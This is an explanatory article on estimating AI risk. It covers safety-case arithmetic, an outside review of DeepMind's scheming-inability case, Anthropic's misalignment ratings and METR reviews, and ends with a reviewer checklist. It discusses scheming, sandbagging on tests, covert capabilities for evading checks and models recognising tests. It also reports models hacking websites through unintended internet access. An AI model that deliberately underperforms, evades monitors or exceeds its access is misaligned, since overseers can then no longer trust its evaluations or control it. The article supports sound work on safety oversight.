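A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The chatbot's makers might claim that it will cause fewer than one injury a month, because:

1. the test questions resemble what the public asks;
2. the grader recognises dangerous answers;
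3. users check doses as often as the survey suggests;
4. the poison centres' records apply to these users;
5. no other kind of error matters much.

Suppose the makers are 95% confident in each of the five claims their argument needs. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the makers don't know how the claims are related, they can only conclude that the chance is at least 75%. In the worst case, no two claims are ever false together, so their 5% chances of being false add up to 25%. In the best case, the claims are false only when one underlying mistake makes all five false at once, so the chance that they all hold is 95%.

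The makers would need 99% confidence in each of the five claims to be 95% confident in all of them. In a longer argument with 20 independent claims at 95% each, confidence in all of them falls to 36%. If the claims aren't independent, 95% confidence in each doesn't guarantee any minimum confidence in all 20. Murray and colleagues say that one challenge of putting numbers on safety cases is the need for extremely high confidence in every smaller claim, and that this partly applies to their own method.

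Assuming that arguments are independent is more dangerous when a safety case offers several and needs only one to succeed. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 4% if they're independent, but 20% if the same mistake would defeat both.

The 77% is the makers' confidence that their whole argument holds. If part of the argument failed, the chatbot might still cause fewer than one injury a month, so the remaining 23% is not the chance that the chatbot is unsafe, let alone the chance that it will injure a particular user.

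### An outside review of a safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging by its test results, lacked at least one of these.

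In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument. Most of them belong to a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, and one works at SaferAI. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the main claim, so the reviewers had to define it themselves before they turned to the evidence. They chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

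To challenge the first premise, the reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it supports their point only if severe harm is defined more loosely. Both cases were also accidents. A saboteur would have to hide their intent, although passing sabotage off as a mistake might not take exceptional skill.

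For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The chatbot gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 test questions. A chatbot that gives 1 dangerous answer in 25,000 would pass this test 89% of the time, and one that gives 1 in 1,000 would pass 5% of the time. Passing is 18 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate over the higher one. But a chatbot that gives 1 in 5,000 would pass 55% of the time, so the test hardly helps to distinguish 1 in 25,000 from 1 in 5,000.

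The reviewers similarly found that Google DeepMind's evidence gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that the model would lack it in real use. The results for situational awareness followed the same pattern. The reviewers gave these judgements in words because the pieces of evidence overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective.

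Google DeepMind's two sets of test results don't provide independent protection, even though it needed only one of the two abilities to be missing. The reviewers pointed out that it had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that could do this might fail both sets of tests on purpose.

Google DeepMind also gave no overall confidence level and did not say what would make the safety case out of date. The second omission matters because the safety case depends on the AI lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of them.

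The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one. That is a harsh standard for what may have been a research exercise. They could find so much to criticise largely because the safety case was unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses, which they also praised.

### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

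Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses its judgement about likelihood almost entirely in words. As of early December, it is the latest in a series that began with a pilot in 2025. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman described that pilot as the company's first attempt at a safety case for misalignment.

The August report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. One section deals with the risk that a misaligned model deliberately, not by honest mistake, uses its access to an organisation's systems to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training data of future models.

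Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into three parts: known misalignment, which it already has reason to think exists; pervasive unknown misalignment, which would show up across a broad range of situations; and context-dependent unknown misalignment, which appears only under narrow conditions that testing might miss. The risk from each part is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents.

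| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's rating | Would catastrophic harm be mitigated? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in severe form | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

A reader can't calculate a probability from these words alone. Assuming pervasive misalignment would lead to a catastrophe unless someone prevented it, if "very unlikely" means a 10% chance of such misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance of prevention, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 4% (10% × 40%). If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, the chance is 0.04%.

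#### From "unlikely" to "very unlikely"

Anthropic rates severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four arguments, each of which supports only a weaker rating on its own. Its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each support a rating of "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately harmful training and the way it trained the current models each support "somewhat unlikely".

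Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the initial probability that the misalignment exists is 50%, and that each "unlikely" argument alone would reduce it to 15% and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 30%. If the four arguments are independent, together they reduce it to 0.6%.

However, the four arguments are not fully independent. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the checks on their behaviour. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models do have such capabilities. In that case the four arguments provide no information, and the odds are even again. The overall probability of severe pervasive misalignment is then 5.5%, nearly ten times as high as when the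 arguments are treated as independent. About nine-tenths of that probability comes from the chance that the shared assumption is false.

The evidence for this assumption comes mostly from tests in which the models were poor at reasoning without writing down their steps, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. A model that was good at hiding its abilities could have hidden them in these tests too. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and also warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

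#### The overall rating

Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a claim-by-claim review of the document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could not consistently rate the total risk "very low". It had separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be lower than one of its parts. This would have been obvious if Anthropic had used numbers.

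Mowshowitz agreed that a catastrophe in the near term is unlikely but leaned towards a rating of "medium". He disputed that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment. He argued that misalignment still unknown to the company would have escaped all of its checks, and that a company so badly mistaken about its models would be poorly placed to stop them. This is a strong objection, because the chance of preventing the harm has to be estimated for cases in which the misalignment exists.

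He also doubted that the company would notice a problem. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. This weakens any argument that relies on nobody having seen a problem, though it doesn't show that the models have hidden goals.

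Anthropic sorted the dangers into eight pathways and argued that its list was sufficient. Mowshowitz replied that a company's success with eight dangers it has thought of is poor evidence of how it would handle one it hasn't.

Anthropic also retroactively raised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low" after discovering that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap. Anthropic was right to correct the rating. If it had published a range in February, readers could have seen how far it had allowed for undiscovered problems like this one.

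#### What the outside reviewers could see

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both documents. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the February argument about the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research. Some of METR's conclusions drew on evidence that the public can't see. The reviewers had read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of their questions. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

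METR worked under tighter limits when reviewing the August section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. Reviewers who see only the document can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate or complete.

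### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

An estimate leads to a decision only if somebody has said how much risk is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages of risk management and puts the criteria for acceptable risk in the first, before anyone has analysed the risk. If the chatbot's makers chose their limit after seeing the estimate of 0.4 injuries a month, they would be tempted to set it above 0.4.

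Aviation has a risk threshold of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but manufacturers can't show by flying alone that they meet it. By the zero-failure rule, they would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 60 years for a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of components and add backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A neural network has no comparable parts, so an AI developer can't reach such a low figure in the same way.

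At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation. They could base these thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or how people would use the model, and most have chosen capabilities. Anthropic, for example, tests what share of the company's past technical problems a model can diagnose. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

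The case for capability thresholds is mainly practical. A developer can test a model's capabilities before release, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. But they acknowledge that risk estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions, and may give a very broad range where a regulator needs a clear line. A company that wants to release a model could also choose assumptions that bring the estimate below the limit.

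The case for risk thresholds is that they directly limit the risk of harm, which is what people care about. A score of 62.8% doesn't show how many people could misuse a model, how hard they would try or how much damage they would do. Murray and colleagues add that a capability may be harmless by itself but dangerous in combination with another, which separate limits on each capability would miss. With a risk threshold, a developer's safeguards also count in its favor, and the risk can be compared with risks in other industries.

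A government could set the tolerable level of risk, and assessors could work out which test scores probably indicate a higher one. Murray and colleagues give the example of a benchmark score above which one can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. Developers would then have a test they can run, and critics could challenge the reasoning that links the score to the damage. But an error in that reasoning would set the wrong limit for every model.

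Raman and colleagues also recommend judging increases in risk against an appropriate base case. If each company uses its rivals' latest models as the base case for its new model, every release may add little risk while the total risk keeps growing. A comparison with a world without AI would show this growth, but it becomes harder to make as people use AI for more things.

Either kind of threshold is useful only if companies keep to it. Anthropic revised the wording of two of its thresholds in August. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way around it. Some revisions are reasonable, since early thresholds are often badly worded. But when a company revises a threshold just before a release, it's hard to tell whether the change is an improvement or an excuse.

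### When the best estimate passes and the range fails

Suppose a regulator allows the chatbot to cause at most one injury a month. The best estimate, 0.4, is within that limit, but the upper end of the 90% range, 2.0, is above it.

Whether the chatbot passes depends on which figure the limit applies to. If the limit applies to the average over all the possible rates, the chatbot passes when the errors in the three steps are independent, because the average is 0.64, but fails when the errors are correlated, because the average is 1.4. The chance that the true rate is above the limit is 17% with independent errors and 28% with correlated errors. A regulator who wants that chance to be at most 5% needs to state that, because "no more than one injury a month" doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the average or what chance of exceeding it is acceptable.

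Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty. If the errors are independent and the uncertainty is a factor of 5, the best estimate must be about 0.2 injuries a month to keep the upper end of the range at one. The makers could reach this by halving the rate of dangerous answers.

They could also offer the chatbot to only half as many people at first. At 1 million conversations a month, the range would be 0.04 to 1.0 injuries. This would satisfy a limit on total injuries, but every user would face the same risk as before. If the regulator had set the limit per conversation, a smaller release would not help them meet it.

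More research is slower. If the makers also narrowed the uncertainty in the second step to a factor of 1.5 and the best estimate did not change, the upper end would fall only to 1.4. They would have to do the same for all three steps to bring it down to 0.8. The research might also raise the best estimate, and then the chatbot would fail more clearly.

If the chatbot's marginal risk is negative, keeping it off the market also causes harm, because more people are injured without it than with it. A limit on the injuries the chatbot itself causes doesn't account for the injuries it prevents. A regulator might still enforce the limit to protect the people whom the chatbot would injure, but that is a judgement about who should bear the risk, and a more precise injury rate wouldn't settle it.

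### A checklist for reviewers

Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to do some of the analysis themselves before they read the developer's version, so that reading it doesn't limit what they think of. A reviewer could likewise write down what a good answer to each of these questions would look like, then compare it with the developer's answer.

| Subject | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
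| Event | What exactly would have to happen, and would anyone be able to tell that it had? | "Severe harm" with no definition |
| Exposure | How much use does the estimate cover, and over what period? | A rate per conversation with no number of conversations |
| Baseline | What would happen without the system? | A comparison only with rival AI models |
| Range | How far off could the figure be, and with what confidence? | A single number, or a word that nobody has defined |
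| Dependence | Which one mistake would make several parts of the estimate wrong? | Several tests that a model could fail on purpose |
| Missing scenarios | How else could the harm come about? | A list of only those dangers that the developer has already dealt with |
| Who made the estimate | What did they stand to gain, and what could outsiders check? | Reviewers who saw the argument but not the evidence |
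| What would change it | Which result would raise or lower the estimate, and when does it expire? | A rating that no future incident could contradict |
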